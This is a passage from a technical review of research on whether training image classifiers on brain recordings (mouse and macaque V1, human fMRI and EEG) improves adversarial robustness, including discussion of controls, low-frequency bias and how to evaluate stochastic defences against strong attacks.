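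Willeke and colleagues built their model to predict neural activity and decode behaviour, and did not present it as a way to make image classifiers robust. Andreas Tolias, a co-author of both original studies, led related work on models with about a billion parameters. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes this work and lists AI systems that learn more like biological brains as one possible application. A direct test of whether these models improve robustness would be to train two classifiers on full-size colour images, one with such a model as its teacher and one with a control teacher trained without neural data.

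## Does data from human brains help, and does the brain area matter?

Networks trained to match human brain scans resist small adversarial perturbations better than ordinary networks do, and responses from later visual areas help more than responses from V1. It is unclear whether later areas help more because of their place in the ventral stream or because their responses carry more information about object categories. Training on EEG, which records voltages from the scalp, improves robustness by only a few percentage points, and training on scrambled or random signals produces part of that gain.

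The animal studies recorded from individual neurons, which usually requires surgery. Researchers can record from people without surgery while showing them thousands of colour photographs, but the measurements are much coarser.

### What fMRI and EEG measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. A voxel 1.8 mm wide typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and its response roughly reflects their combined activity. If half of them respond most strongly to vertical edges and half to horizontal ones, the voxel responds about equally to both.

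The delay also hides the order of events. V1 responds to a picture within a fraction of a second and then receives feedback from later areas, but a scan combines the initial response and the feedback.

EEG, by contrast, can follow activity from one hundredth of a second to the next, but each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from a wide area of cortex. Both methods are noisy, so researchers show the same picture several times and average the responses.

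### Guidance from seven visual areas

*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared seven areas of the human visual cortex as training targets. It used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI scans from people looking at COCO photographs. The main results come from the participant with the cleanest data, who saw 9,841 pictures, most of them three times.

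For each area, Shao and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to predict the area's responses from the picture, using 8,859 pictures for training and 982 for testing. They then froze these predictors and used them as teachers. The student was another ResNet18, which learned to classify a 50-category subset of ImageNet chosen to resemble the COCO photographs. It had an extra output layer, the neural head, and its loss was

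L = L_task + α‖h(z) − g(x)‖².

Here g(x) is the predicted brain response to picture x, z is the student's last layer of features, and h is the neural head. Because h takes z as input, the neural loss can shape the whole network, whereas in the macaque V1 study it could shape only the early layers.

Of the four control networks, one had no neural head and one imitated an untrained predictor with random weights. The other two imitated the V1 or TO predictor, but the predictor received a different picture from the one the student was classifying. All four were about equally vulnerable to PGD, and all seven guided networks were less vulnerable.

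The table ranks the areas by the robustness they produced. The noise ceiling is the average share of variation in a voxel's responses that comes from the picture rather than from noise.

| Area | What it is known for | Noise ceiling | Robustness of the guided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Edges and other local detail | 31% | Above the controls |
| V2 | Local detail, texture boundaries | 30% | About the same as V1 |
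| V4 | Intermediate features | 32% | Higher |
| LO (lateral occipital) | Whole shapes | 29% | Higher than V4 |
| VO (ventral occipital) | Objects | 32% | Higher than LO |
| PHC (parahippocampal) | Scenes | 30% | Higher than LO |
| TO (temporal occipital) | Motion, three-dimensional shape | 43% | Highest |

Shao and colleagues report accuracy under attack as a share of each network's clean accuracy, which can mislead. A network that falls from 80% to 40% scores 50%, while one that falls from 60% to 36% scores 60%, although it recognizes fewer attacked pictures. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead summarizes the same project's results by the area under the curve of accuracy under attack, without dividing by clean accuracy, for L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. Robustness still rises towards the later brain areas,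 with little variation between five training runs.

The order also held under AutoAttack, single-step attacks and DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the model's predicted category for a picture. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, but the gains were smaller.

Shao and colleagues also tested the networks on image captioning. They removed both output layers, froze the rest of each network and trained a second network to write captions from the frozen network's features. Caption quality under a PGD attack ranked the networks in the same order. The original classification layer was gone, so the added robustness must lie at least partly in the features.

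The shuffled controls are a fairly weak test. If a network's target always comes from another, randomly chosen picture, the neural head can do no better than output the average brain response, so this training should have little effect on the features. A harder control would use a predictor of the same size trained on the same COCO photographs to recognize objects, with no brain data. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the brain data and how much from having a second network as a teacher.

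### Do later areas really teach more?

Signal quality could explain why TO came first. TO has a noise ceiling of 43%, which means the variance due to the picture is about 0.75 times the variance due to noise, compared with 0.45 times in V1. The TO predictor was also the most accurate of the seven. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this advantage from anything special about TO.

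But signal quality doesn't explain the rest of the order. LO, VO and PHC have about the same noise ceilings as V1 and V2 but produced more robust networks. When Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more participants, the exact order varied, but later areas consistently helped more than early ones. Across all four people, networks guided by V1 or V2 were not more robust than those guided by later areas, even when the early areas had cleaner signals. These comparisons averaged accuracy over L∞ perturbation limits of roughly 2/255 to 3/255.

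The evidence for a difference between early and later areas is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for steady improvement along the ventral stream is weaker. V2 was no better than V1, and it was worse on some other measures. It is also odd for TO to rank highest in a hierarchy of object recognition, because it is a motion-sensitive region that overlaps with what other researchers call the human MT+ complex. Shao and colleagues included TO partly because it may cover the front of a larger region involved in recognizing objects.

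The design may also put early areas at a disadvantage. Responses from every area were used to train the last feature layer, although much earlier layers usually match V1 best. Training the last layer to predict V1 responses makes it keep information about local edges when it needs to summarize the object. A fairer comparison would use each area's responses to train the layer that predicts them best.

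The areas also differ in size. The loss sums squared errors over all of an area's outputs (1,084 for V1), so a larger area can influence the network more unless α compensates. Shao and colleagues tuned α to balance the two tasks, but repeating the comparison with equal numbers of voxels would show whether size matters.

V1 activity may also be a poor training target regardless of the design. *Monkey upload*, which aligns a network with several stages of the macaque visual system, argues that V1 responds to simple features such as edges and bars and is therefore very sensitive to slight changes in the image. A network that copied this sensitivity in its last layer would be less robust to such changes.

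*Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness* (Shao, 2025), a dissertation on the same project, attributes robustness to the transformation of responses across the visual hierarchy rather than to any single region. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because each network learned from only one region. Training a network with early areas guiding its early layers and later areas guiding its later layers would come closer to testing this.

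### Separating object categories

Later areas may help mainly because they group pictures by category. Shao, Ma and colleagues examined this possibility in the May 2025 revision of their paper, titled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, using category manifolds. A category manifold is the set of all response patterns that pictures of one category produce.

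As an invented example, suppose the centres of the "dog" and "cat" manifolds are 10 units apart and each manifold extends 4 units from its centre. With the boundary halfway between them, the dog picture closest to the boundary is 1 unit from being classified as a cat. If each manifold shrinks to 2 units, that distance grows to 3, so an attack has to move the response three times as far. The network is no more robust, however, if it also becomes so sensitive to pixel changes that the same perturbation moves the response three times as far.

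In the scans, manifolds were smaller and easier to separate with a flat boundary in later areas. The guided networks inherited these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted their gains in robustness. Shao and colleagues also tried "manifold guidance", which trains a network to match only the overall geometry of the categories, not the response to each picture. This alone reproduced the advantage of later areas, at least qualitatively.

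Manifold guidance is the best evidence that category structure matters, but it also weakens the case for brain data. If category geometry is enough, a training method that produced compact, well-separated categories without brain scans might work just as well. In the 2026 tests, even the unguided network's response geometry was closer to that of TO than to that of V1 or V4. Shao, Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because later areas group pictures by category, much as a classifier learns to do. The TO target may therefore conflict less with classification than the V1 target.

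A study of a much larger set of models gives reason to doubt that the ventral stream is organized mainly to separate categories. In a conference talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025), Conwell and Bonner compared 21 measures of manifold geometry in more than 1,200 networks. The manifolds' signal-to-noise ratio, a measure previously linked to learning categories from a few examples, best predicted how well a network matched human visual cortex. It did better than recognition accuracy and manifold capacity, which describes how many categories a flat boundary can separate. They conclude that the ventral stream is more like a store of useful features than an ideal classifier. They didn't test robustness, so separable categories could still explain why the guided networks are harder to attack.

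### Is it just smoothing?

Many regularization methods make a network's output change more slowly as the image changes, which tends to help against small attacks. Shao and colleagues measured this by searching the neighbourhood of each image for the point where the gradient of the loss is largest, then computing

smoothness = exp(−max‖∇ₓL‖₂).

A maximum gradient of 0.5 gives a smoothness score of 0.61, and a maximum of 2 gives 0.14. The guided networks were smoother than the controls. Smoothness rose from the earlier to the later brain areas, except that V2 scored slightly below V1.

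Shao and colleagues trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, to test whether ordinary smoothing would have the same effect. These networks covered a similar range of smoothness, and stronger weight decay also made them more robust to PGD. But they relied less on shape than the networks guided by later areas, and at equal smoothness they did worse on adversarial images computed from the unguided network.

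The difference in shape bias shows that neural guidance does something other than smoothing. The attack result is harder to interpret, because perturbations transfer best between similar networks. In a representational similarity analysis, the weight-decay networks were closer to the unguided network than the guided networks were, so perturbations made on the unguided network would fool the weight-decay networks more often even if they were no less robust in general. Comparing white-box accuracy at equal smoothness would avoid this problem. Shao, Ren and colleagues found in 2026 that a preference for particular spatial frequencies doesn't fully account for the guided networks' gains either.

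### Small gains from EEG

Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used EEG from ten people who viewed 16,540 photographs of objects in 1,654 categories, each four times. They kept the signals from 17 electrodes over the back of the head at 100 time points per photograph, from 200 milliseconds before it appeared to 800 milliseconds after. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify the photographs and to predict all 1,700 EEG values at once. The loss balanced the two tasks automatically, as in Safarani and colleagues' macaque study.

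They tried 24 designs for the EEG branch, which differed in layer type and in which of ResNet-50's four main blocks they read from. With ten participants and three random starts, this made 720 networks. The table shows three of these designs. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over an ordinary ResNet-50, averaged over participants, random starts and a range of attack sizes. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

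| EEG branch | Correlation of predicted and real EEG | Gain, L2 PGD | Gain, L∞ PGD | Gain, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 3 and 4, simple layers | 0.296 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Block 3, transformer | 0.309 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Block 4, simple layers | 0.264 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Every design gained some robustness on average, which supports the word "consistent" in the title. The gains were also limited, as the title says, and the attacks were weak. Guo and colleagues describe an L2 budget of 1.0 as strong, but it is too small to change every pixel value by 1/255. Seven of the ten L∞ budgets in the average were at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

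Networks trained on shuffled EEG or random numbers also became more robust, though less so than the best network trained on real EEG. The 8-point gain therefore overstates what the brain signals themselves contributed. Guo and colleagues say that the benefit from signal statistics alone deserves study in its own right.

Designs that predicted EEG better were generally more robust. Prediction accuracy accounted for 53% to 61% of the variance in robustness gains among the 24 designs, depending on the attack. (The paper's text calls these figures correlations, but its graph labels them R², and the tabulated results for L2 PGD match an R² of 0.61.) The relationship was strongest for EEG from 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Guo and colleagues chose the window's length and position for that reason, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

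The relationship between EEG prediction and robustness may also be due more to the branch designs than to the brain data. Branches that combined blocks 3 and 4 tended to do well at both, perhaps because they let the EEG loss influence the network at two depths. The design that predicted EEG best was not the most robust. Varying the quality of the EEG while keeping the design fixed would better test whether learning more from the brain improves robustness.

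The networks trained on electrode recordings best predicted signals from the three electrodes over the earliest visual areas, but their robustness was more closely related to how well they predicted signals from five electrodes slightly further forward. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that later stages of visual processing contribute more, which agrees with the fMRI results. The support is weak because every network was trained on all 17 electrodes together, and neighbouring electrodes pick up overlapping signals. Training separate networks on the two groups would show whether signals from the five electrodes improve robustness more.

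## Why does matching neural data help?

No single explanation covers all the experiments. Mouse V1 data seem to help mainly by making a network rely on coarse image structure, and methods that use no neural data can produce similar gains. Networks trained on human brain scans also rely more on coarse structure, but training other networks to do the same reproduces little of their robustness. In several experiments, scrambled recordings helped too, so part of the benefit does not depend on how a brain responds to particular images.

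### A preference for coarse structure

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed that neural data help partly by shifting a network towards low spatial frequencies. They tested a ResNet18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 with the mouse similarities, and a VGG-19 co-trained on greyscale Tiny ImageNet and the macaque responses. For each test image, they picked a wrong category at random, searched for perturbations that would make the network choose it, and kept the smallest that worked.

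They measured the networks' frequency preference with hybrid images. Each hybrid combines two pictures from different categories, such as a frog and a truck. It contains the frog's patterns below a chosen mixing frequency and the truck's patterns above it. At a very low mixing frequency, the hybrid is almost entirely truck. Raising the frequency adds more of the frog, and at the reversal frequency the network is equally likely to give either answer. A lower reversal frequency means that the network gives more weight to coarse structure.

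A second measure is the half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies. It shows how fine the most harmful patterns are.

| Measure | Ordinary ResNet18 | With mouse data | Ordinary VGG-19 | With monkey data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation at which half the attacks succeed | 1.25/255 | 2.89/255 | 1.84/255 | 2.46/255 |
| Reversal frequency | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |
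| Half-power frequency | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |

The reversal frequency is expressed as a fraction of the finest detail that the pixel grid can show, which is 16 cycles of light and dark across a 32-pixel row. Converted to cycles per image, the mouse data lowered the reversal frequency from 8.4 to 5.9.

The mouse results fit the hypothesis well, but the monkey results fit it less well because the tolerated perturbation grew by a third while the half-power frequency barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features unrelated to low frequencies.

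In the original mouse study, the median perturbation rose only from about 0.6/255 to 0.9/255. These sizes are not directly comparable with those here, because the attacker in the mouse study could cause any error, while each attack here had to reach one particular category, which is harder.

### Why mouse and monkey data differ

Mice see much less detail than monkeys, and the experimenters also showed them much larger pictures. Li and colleagues combine published measurements of V1 with the size of the pictures in each experiment. A typical mouse V1 neuron prefers 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the pictures were about 67.5 degrees high. For monkeys, the figures are 2.43 cycles per degree and 6.7 degrees. Multiplying them gives

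mouse: 0.04 × 67.5 = 2.7 cycles per image,

monkey: 2.43 × 6.7 = 16.3 cycles per image.

Mouse V1 therefore responded to much coarser parts of the pictures, which could explain why its data shifted the network further.

By this calculation, the frequency preference also depends on how large the pictures looked to the animal. If low frequencies were the whole explanation, recordings from monkeys that saw the same pictures at about 1.1 degrees should work as well as the mouse recordings, since 2.43 × 1.1 is also 2.7. None of these studies varied the picture size to test this.

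### Blur as a defence

If relying on coarse structure makes a network robust, removing fine detail from its input should help too. Li and colleagues put a fixed Gaussian blur in front of a ResNet18 and trained it on colour CIFAR-10. For an image N pixels wide, a blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the strength of a pattern with f cycles per image by

exp(−2π²σ²f²/N²).

The Gaussian blur had σ = 1.5 pixels. On a 32-pixel-wide image, this preserves 84% of the amplitude of a pattern with 2 cycles per image but only 0.2% for one with 12. An attacker can still add coarse patterns, but fine ones almost disappear before they reach the network. Gradients pass through the blur, so white-box attacks can take it into account.

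Blurring made the network more robust to attacks and common corruptions, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%. Another filter, which kept only the 512 directions in which the training images varied most, also helped. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so the two filters remove much of the same fine detail.

On CIFAR-10, all the tested networks that other researchers had made robust with adversarial training or data augmentation also relied more on low frequencies than ordinary networks did. The benefit of blurring was limited, because accuracy on corrupted images eventually fell as the blur grew from σ = 1 to σ = 3.

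The relationship was weaker on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks relied more on low frequencies than an ordinary network but did worse on corrupted images, which Li and colleagues attribute to these networks' low accuracy on clean images. The amount of blur also predicted the other networks' results less well, and Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features in larger photographs may not be coarse.

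Blur is a strong alternative to the mouse data, but Li and colleagues left the mouse-trained network out of this comparison because it used greyscale images. We therefore don't know whether a greyscale network with blur and the same clean accuracy would be as robust.

### Similarities computed from pixels

Attias and colleagues tested whether the mouse method needs neural recordings. They kept its loss function but replaced the similarities from mouse V1 with similarities between the images' pixels.

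Pixel similarity mostly reflects coarse structure. Suppose coarse patterns account for 90% of the contrast energy in each of two images. The similarity is 0.9 if the coarse patterns match perfectly and the fine ones are unrelated, but only 0.1 if the reverse is true.

Plain pixel similarities worked only partly. They made a ResNet18 somewhat more robust to random noise and to the Boundary Attack, a black-box method that starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it while the network's answer stays wrong. They did not help against perturbations computed from another network. Attias and colleagues then simplified the targets, using a threshold T that they usually set to 0.8:

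- The target is 1 if the pixel similarity is above T.
- The target is −1 if it is below −T.
- The target is 0 otherwise.

Two images with a pixel similarity of 0.85 should therefore produce nearly the same response, while two with a similarity of 0.5 should produce unrelated responses. In effect, the loss treats very similar images as slightly perturbed copies of each other and pushes apart the responses to most other pairs.

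The network trained with pixel targets matched the one trained on the mouse similarities in all three tests. It also performed better on images with common corruptions, especially high-frequency ones. Even 100 images were enough for a clear gain. Neither the pixel targets nor the mouse targets helped against SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one pixel or one frequency component at a time.

This is good evidence that a network can get the benefits of the mouse method without mouse data, at least on small images and in these tests. It doesn't prove that the mouse data work the same way, because two different targets can produce equal robustness. Attias and colleagues also used only black-box attacks, and they chose the threshold partly by how well it worked against such attacks.

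Plain pixel similarities give a weaker result. They correlate at 0.83 with the mouse model's similarities, and so account for about 69% of the variation in them, but they don't transfer all of the robustness. One visible difference is that the mouse similarities cover a wider range, and thresholding also stretches the range.

### What scrambled recordings can teach a network

A regularizer can help by discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely, whatever target it uses. Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (*Improved object recognition using neural networks*, 2019) tested this with similarities from 392 V1 neurons in three anaesthetized macaques. They trained CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 and applied the neural loss only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data.

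One control shuffled the images separately for each neuron. This keeps each neuron's distribution of firing rates but removes any information about what the neuron responds to. Two other controls used random numbers, one with the same mean and standard deviation as the V1 data and one with a much higher mean.

Real V1 data raised accuracy slightly, and shuffled data did almost as well. Both also made the network's mistakes more sensible, raising the share of errors within the right broad group, such as calling a mouse a hamster, from 22.8% to 23.9%. That share was 23.7% for random numbers with V1-like statistics and 22.6% for random numbers with the higher mean.

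The definition of similarity suggests why the mean matters. Federer and colleagues computed cosine similarity without first subtracting the mean, so for two long lists of independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the similarity is close to

μ²/(μ² + σ²).

It is about 0.42 with the V1 values of μ = 0.495 and σ = 0.582, and about 0.99 with μ = 5 and the same σ. The first target therefore trains a network to respond quite differently to different images, while the second trains it to respond almost identically to all of them. This agrees with their finding that responses in the network's V1 layer varied more from image to image after training on V1 data.

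Federer and colleagues also mislabeled 10% to 50% of the training images. Networks trained with V1 data were more robust to the wrong labels, and random targets with V1-like statistics helped too. Robustness to image noise or adversarial attacks is a different property, which they did not test.

Pirlot and colleagues tested the network against a single-step gradient attack. Because real recordings protected it better than shuffled ones, they conclude that the brain's detailed image representations contribute to robustness, and that the recordings' overall statistics alone don't explain it.

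The evidence for this conclusion is weak. In the main comparison, the neural loss made up half of the total loss for the real data and three-quarters for the shuffled data, because those settings gave the highest accuracy for each. A further test included random numbers unrelated to V1 as targets. With every target, the network did better than the baseline against weaker attacks. Against stronger attacks, random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution worked better than the real recordings.

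### What each control can rule out

Shuffling has had very different effects across studies. It preserved more than half of the gain in L∞ robustness in the mouse study but none of the gain on corruptions in the macaque co-training study. In the human fMRI study, Shao and colleagues found no benefit from mismatched responses.

Part of the reason may be that these controls are not equivalent. A fixed shuffle gives the network the same wrong target for an image, or pair of images, every time. The network can learn this target, and doing so can make its responses to different images more distinct. The fMRI study's control was weaker because the mismatched picture changed each time.

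| Control | What it preserves | What it can rule out if real data do better |
|---|---|---|
| Newly mismatched responses at each step | The extra loss and the average response | A benefit from merely adding a second task or noise |
| Fixed shuffle | The overall spread of responses or similarities | A benefit from those statistics alone |
| Random numbers with V1-like statistics | The mean and standard deviation | A benefit from those two values alone |
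| Pixel similarities | Which images look alike, mostly in coarse structure | A benefit from simple visual resemblance |
| Blur or frequency-biased training | Reliance on chosen frequencies | A benefit from that frequency preference alone |

Real neural data must outperform all of these controls before we can attribute the benefit to the brain's particular responses. The mouse data have outperformed a fixed shuffle, but thresholded pixel similarities did just as well as the mouse data.

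### The narrow band that people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues found in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) that people mainly use a middle band of spatial frequencies. The low-frequency explanation instead assumes that biological vision relies on coarse structure.

Researchers asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories. They added noise to one frequency band at a time and measured how much noise was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, the person or network must depend on that band.

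People depended on a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found a similar band for recognizing letters. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so the highest frequency was roughly 5 to 60 times the lowest. As a result, the networks were disrupted by noise that people could ignore, both coarser and finer than the human band.

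Subramanian and colleagues' results give little support for their suggestion that networks with narrower bands might be more robust. Adversarial training made networks more robust to attacks but widened their bands further, and across all 76 networks, bandwidth had no significant relationship with accuracy under attack. The comparison across networks is limited because the attack was very strong, with a perturbation budget of about 26/255, and most networks without adversarial training did badly.

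A wider band is compatible with Li and colleagues' results. An adversarially trained network can rely more on coarse structure than an ordinary one does, so its performance can drop more when noise covers that structure.

### Imposing the preference directly

Testing whether frequency preferences cause robustness requires changing those preferences without using neural data. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, a conference abstract by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), reports that networks guided by later areas of the human brain rely more on both low frequencies and the human band. But training networks to prefer those frequencies did not improve robustness.

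Shao and colleagues measured the spatial frequencies of the perturbations that fooled seven brain-guided networks and four controls. The more a network's perturbations used the human band, the more robust the network was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the highest frequencies. These correlations can't establish a cause, because many properties change together from early to later brain areas.

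They then imposed the preferences through phase scrambling. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, each with a strength and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. Randomizing the phases of some frequencies preserves their strength but destroys the shapes they form, so a network can learn little about objects from them. Shao and colleagues scrambled 30% or 50% of the training images, leaving only the chosen band intact, and did not alter the test images.

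| Frequencies left intact | Robustness to PGD compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled images |
| Low frequencies only (three versions) | About equal or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |

The perturbations confirmed that the training had shifted the networks' preferences as intended. Low-frequency training shifted them much further than brain guidance did, yet it produced smaller gains. Low frequencies may therefore contribute to the benefit of brain guidance, but they can't account for most of it.

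In most conditions, networks using the human band were about as similar to brain responses in V1, V4 and the later area TO as ordinary networks were. The largest low-frequency shift raised similarity to V1 and V4 slightly, but far less than training on responses from those areas did.

The paper reported a modest gain and the abstract reported none, probably because their methods differed. The abstract used filtering and noise. Training on filtered images gave no gain in the paper either, and its small gain came only from phase scrambling.

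### Can both sets of results be right?

Li and colleagues' blur helped a good deal, while Shao and colleagues' low-frequency training barely helped. A blur layer removes fine detail from every test image, including the attacker's changes, whereas phase scrambling affects only the training images, so fine perturbations still reach the network. Shao and colleagues add that a blur layer also changes the gradients used for training and attacks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a frequency preference.

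A 32-pixel CIFAR image can show at most about 16 cycles across its width, so it can't contain the human band of 28 to 56 cycles. Tiny ImageNet images reach only the bottom of that band. Experiments on images this small therefore can't distinguish a preference for the human band from a preference for low frequencies.

Shao and colleagues also copied Li and colleagues' 1.5-pixel blur in one of their low-frequency settings. By the formula above, that blur halves the strength of a pattern at 4 cycles per image in a 32-pixel picture but at 28 cycles per image in a 224-pixel one, so it is seven times weaker relative to picture size. The weaker blur can't fully explain the small gain, however, because the strictest setting preserved only patterns below 3.5 cycles per image and did little better than ordinary training.

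The source of the neural data may matter most. The mouse loss mainly shaped an early layer and used V1 responses dominated by coarse patterns, so a network could plausibly inherit a frequency preference from them. The fMRI loss acted on the last feature layer and helped most when it used responses from later areas, which also reflect the kind of object in the picture. But Federer and colleagues found that matching recordings from two later areas in macaques, V4 and IT, lowered accuracy, although they note that they may not have found the right training settings.

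To explain the fMRI results, Shao and colleagues favour the idea that the ventral stream makes object categories easier to separate by emphasizing features that differ between objects but stay stable when an object moves or turns. Coarse shape has this property more often than fine texture does, so a preference for low frequencies could emerge as a by-product. This agrees with their earlier finding that matching only the geometry of the categories reproduces the advantage of later areas. The explanation is less convincing for the mouse data, because V1 does little to separate objects by category.

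## Do the adversarial gains survive strong attacks?

Part of the protection that a simulated V1 provides survives careful attacks, but only against perturbations smaller than those in standard benchmarks. At standard sizes, it protects a network much less than adversarial training does. A 2024 defence inspired by eye movements did worse, with a stronger attack cutting its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 62% to 11%.

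### Why blur and noise can defeat a weak attack

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find perturbations that the first one missed. Biological front ends make such misses more likely. For example, a blur removes most of a perturbation computed only on the network behind it. An attack that also computes the gradient through the blur avoids this problem, and such an attack eliminated the apparent robustness of Yue and colleagues' gap-junction filter.

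Noise causes a different problem. A noisy network gives a different gradient each time it processes the same image, and a perturbation that suits one draw of the noise may fail on the next. The attacker therefore has to look for one that works on average:

maximize E[L(x + δ, y; ω)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ω is the random noise and E is the average over it. To estimate the gradient, the attacker runs the network k times on the same image and averages the results:

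g = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x + δ, y; ωᵢ).

This technique is called expectation over transformation (EoT). As an invented example, suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and noise makes single measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient. One measurement gives the right sign about 58% of the time, compared with about 74% for an average of 10 measurements and 98% for an average of 100.

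Noise also makes it harder to say when an attack has succeeded. If a network misclassifies a clean image on 10% of runs, submitting that image ten times unchanged gives a 65% chance of at least one error. A fair test fixes the perturbed image first and then averages accuracy over fresh draws of the noise.

A front end can mask gradients even without noise. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising CNN in front of a frozen classifier and trained it adversarially for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The model was fully differentiable, yet a 50-step PGD attack lowered accuracy by only a few percent. An attack that replaced the misleading gradient with an approximation succeeded almost every time. Picking at random among three such models also defeated Square Attack, which uses no gradients. One of these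 random ensembles, built on an adversarially trained classifier, scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble.

### How VOneNet's designers attacked it

Dapello and colleagues tested their model more carefully than most. They passed gradients through the whole VOneBlock, treating the noise as a separate random input so that it didn't block them, and averaged 10 gradients at each PGD step. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, averaging lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%. With a better step size and 128 gradients per step, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 26.0%, and running 1,000 steps instead of 64 lowered it by only about another half point. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.8%. A simple attack would have overstated VOneResNet50's accuracy by about 10 points, but most of its advantage over ResNet-50 remained under the stronger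 attacks.

VOneNet's accuracy also fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a failure to reach zero under an unlimited budget as a sign of gradient masking, so VOneNet passes this check. The check is easy to pass, because an attack can succeed with large perturbations even if it gets stuck when they must be small.

A test with the noise switched off is more convincing. Dapello and colleagues trained the network with noise, then removed the noise during both the attack and the test. This made the gradient the same every time, so there was nothing to average. The network still kept over half of its gain in robustness. An attack that searches along the boundary between categories gave nearly the same results as PGD on the noise-free network. Random gradients therefore can't explain most of the gain. Training with noise seems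 to have made the later layers rely on features that small perturbations change less.

The rest of the gain, which disappears when the noise is removed, could also be partly genuine. The noisy responses to clean and perturbed images overlap, and this protects the network even from an attacker who averages over the noise perfectly.

The protection is still modest. In Dapello and colleagues' own measurements, VOneResNet50 withstands perturbations about four times as large as ResNet-50 does. ResNet-50's accuracy is close to chance at 1/255, and VOneResNet50's falls to that level at about 4/255, the usual perturbation limit in ImageNet benchmarks.

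### What a failed AutoAttack run shows

Hoak and colleagues excluded all seven VOne models from their survey because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute this failure to altered or masked gradients, and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the models' robustness.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A failed run produces no adversarial images, so it provides no estimate of accuracy. Dapello and colleagues used VOneNet's gradients to attack it, so the gradients are usable. A mismatch between the software and a stochastic network is at least as plausible an explanation for the failure.

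Standard AutoAttack is meant for networks that always give the same answer to the same input. For randomized networks, Croce and Hein used a modified version that averages 20 gradients per step and leaves out FAB. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, so it stops very close to the boundary between categories, where a fresh draw of noise can undo the result. Hoak and colleagues list FAB among their attacks, which suggests that they ran the standard version. According to Boytsov and colleagues, the software gives only an easily missed warning when the model is randomized. RobustBench, the public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack, does not accept randomized models, so a VOneNet with its noise on can't have an official score there.

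Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on six random models, three of them at two perturbation budgets. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack, even with averaging, was much weaker than a tailored attack on networks that randomly transform their inputs. AutoAttack's released random mode also uses only gradient attacks, so it can fail when a defence masks gradients. Hoak and colleagues were right to be suspicious of the published scores, but settling the question requires an attack that runs.

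### Tests by other groups

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, ran such attacks at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. They replaced the first layer of a three-layer CNN with the VOneBlock and compared it with several alternatives. Their PGD attack took 20 steps and averaged 10 gradients at each step. They also used the random version of AutoAttack.

| First layer | Noise | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
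|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | V1-like | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Fixed random filters | V1-like | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering transform | Uniform | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering transform | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The VOneBlock's 9.5% accuracy is slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories. Su and Kempe call its robustness slight but genuine because an ordinary CNN scores zero. However, a classifier this inaccurate has no practical use.

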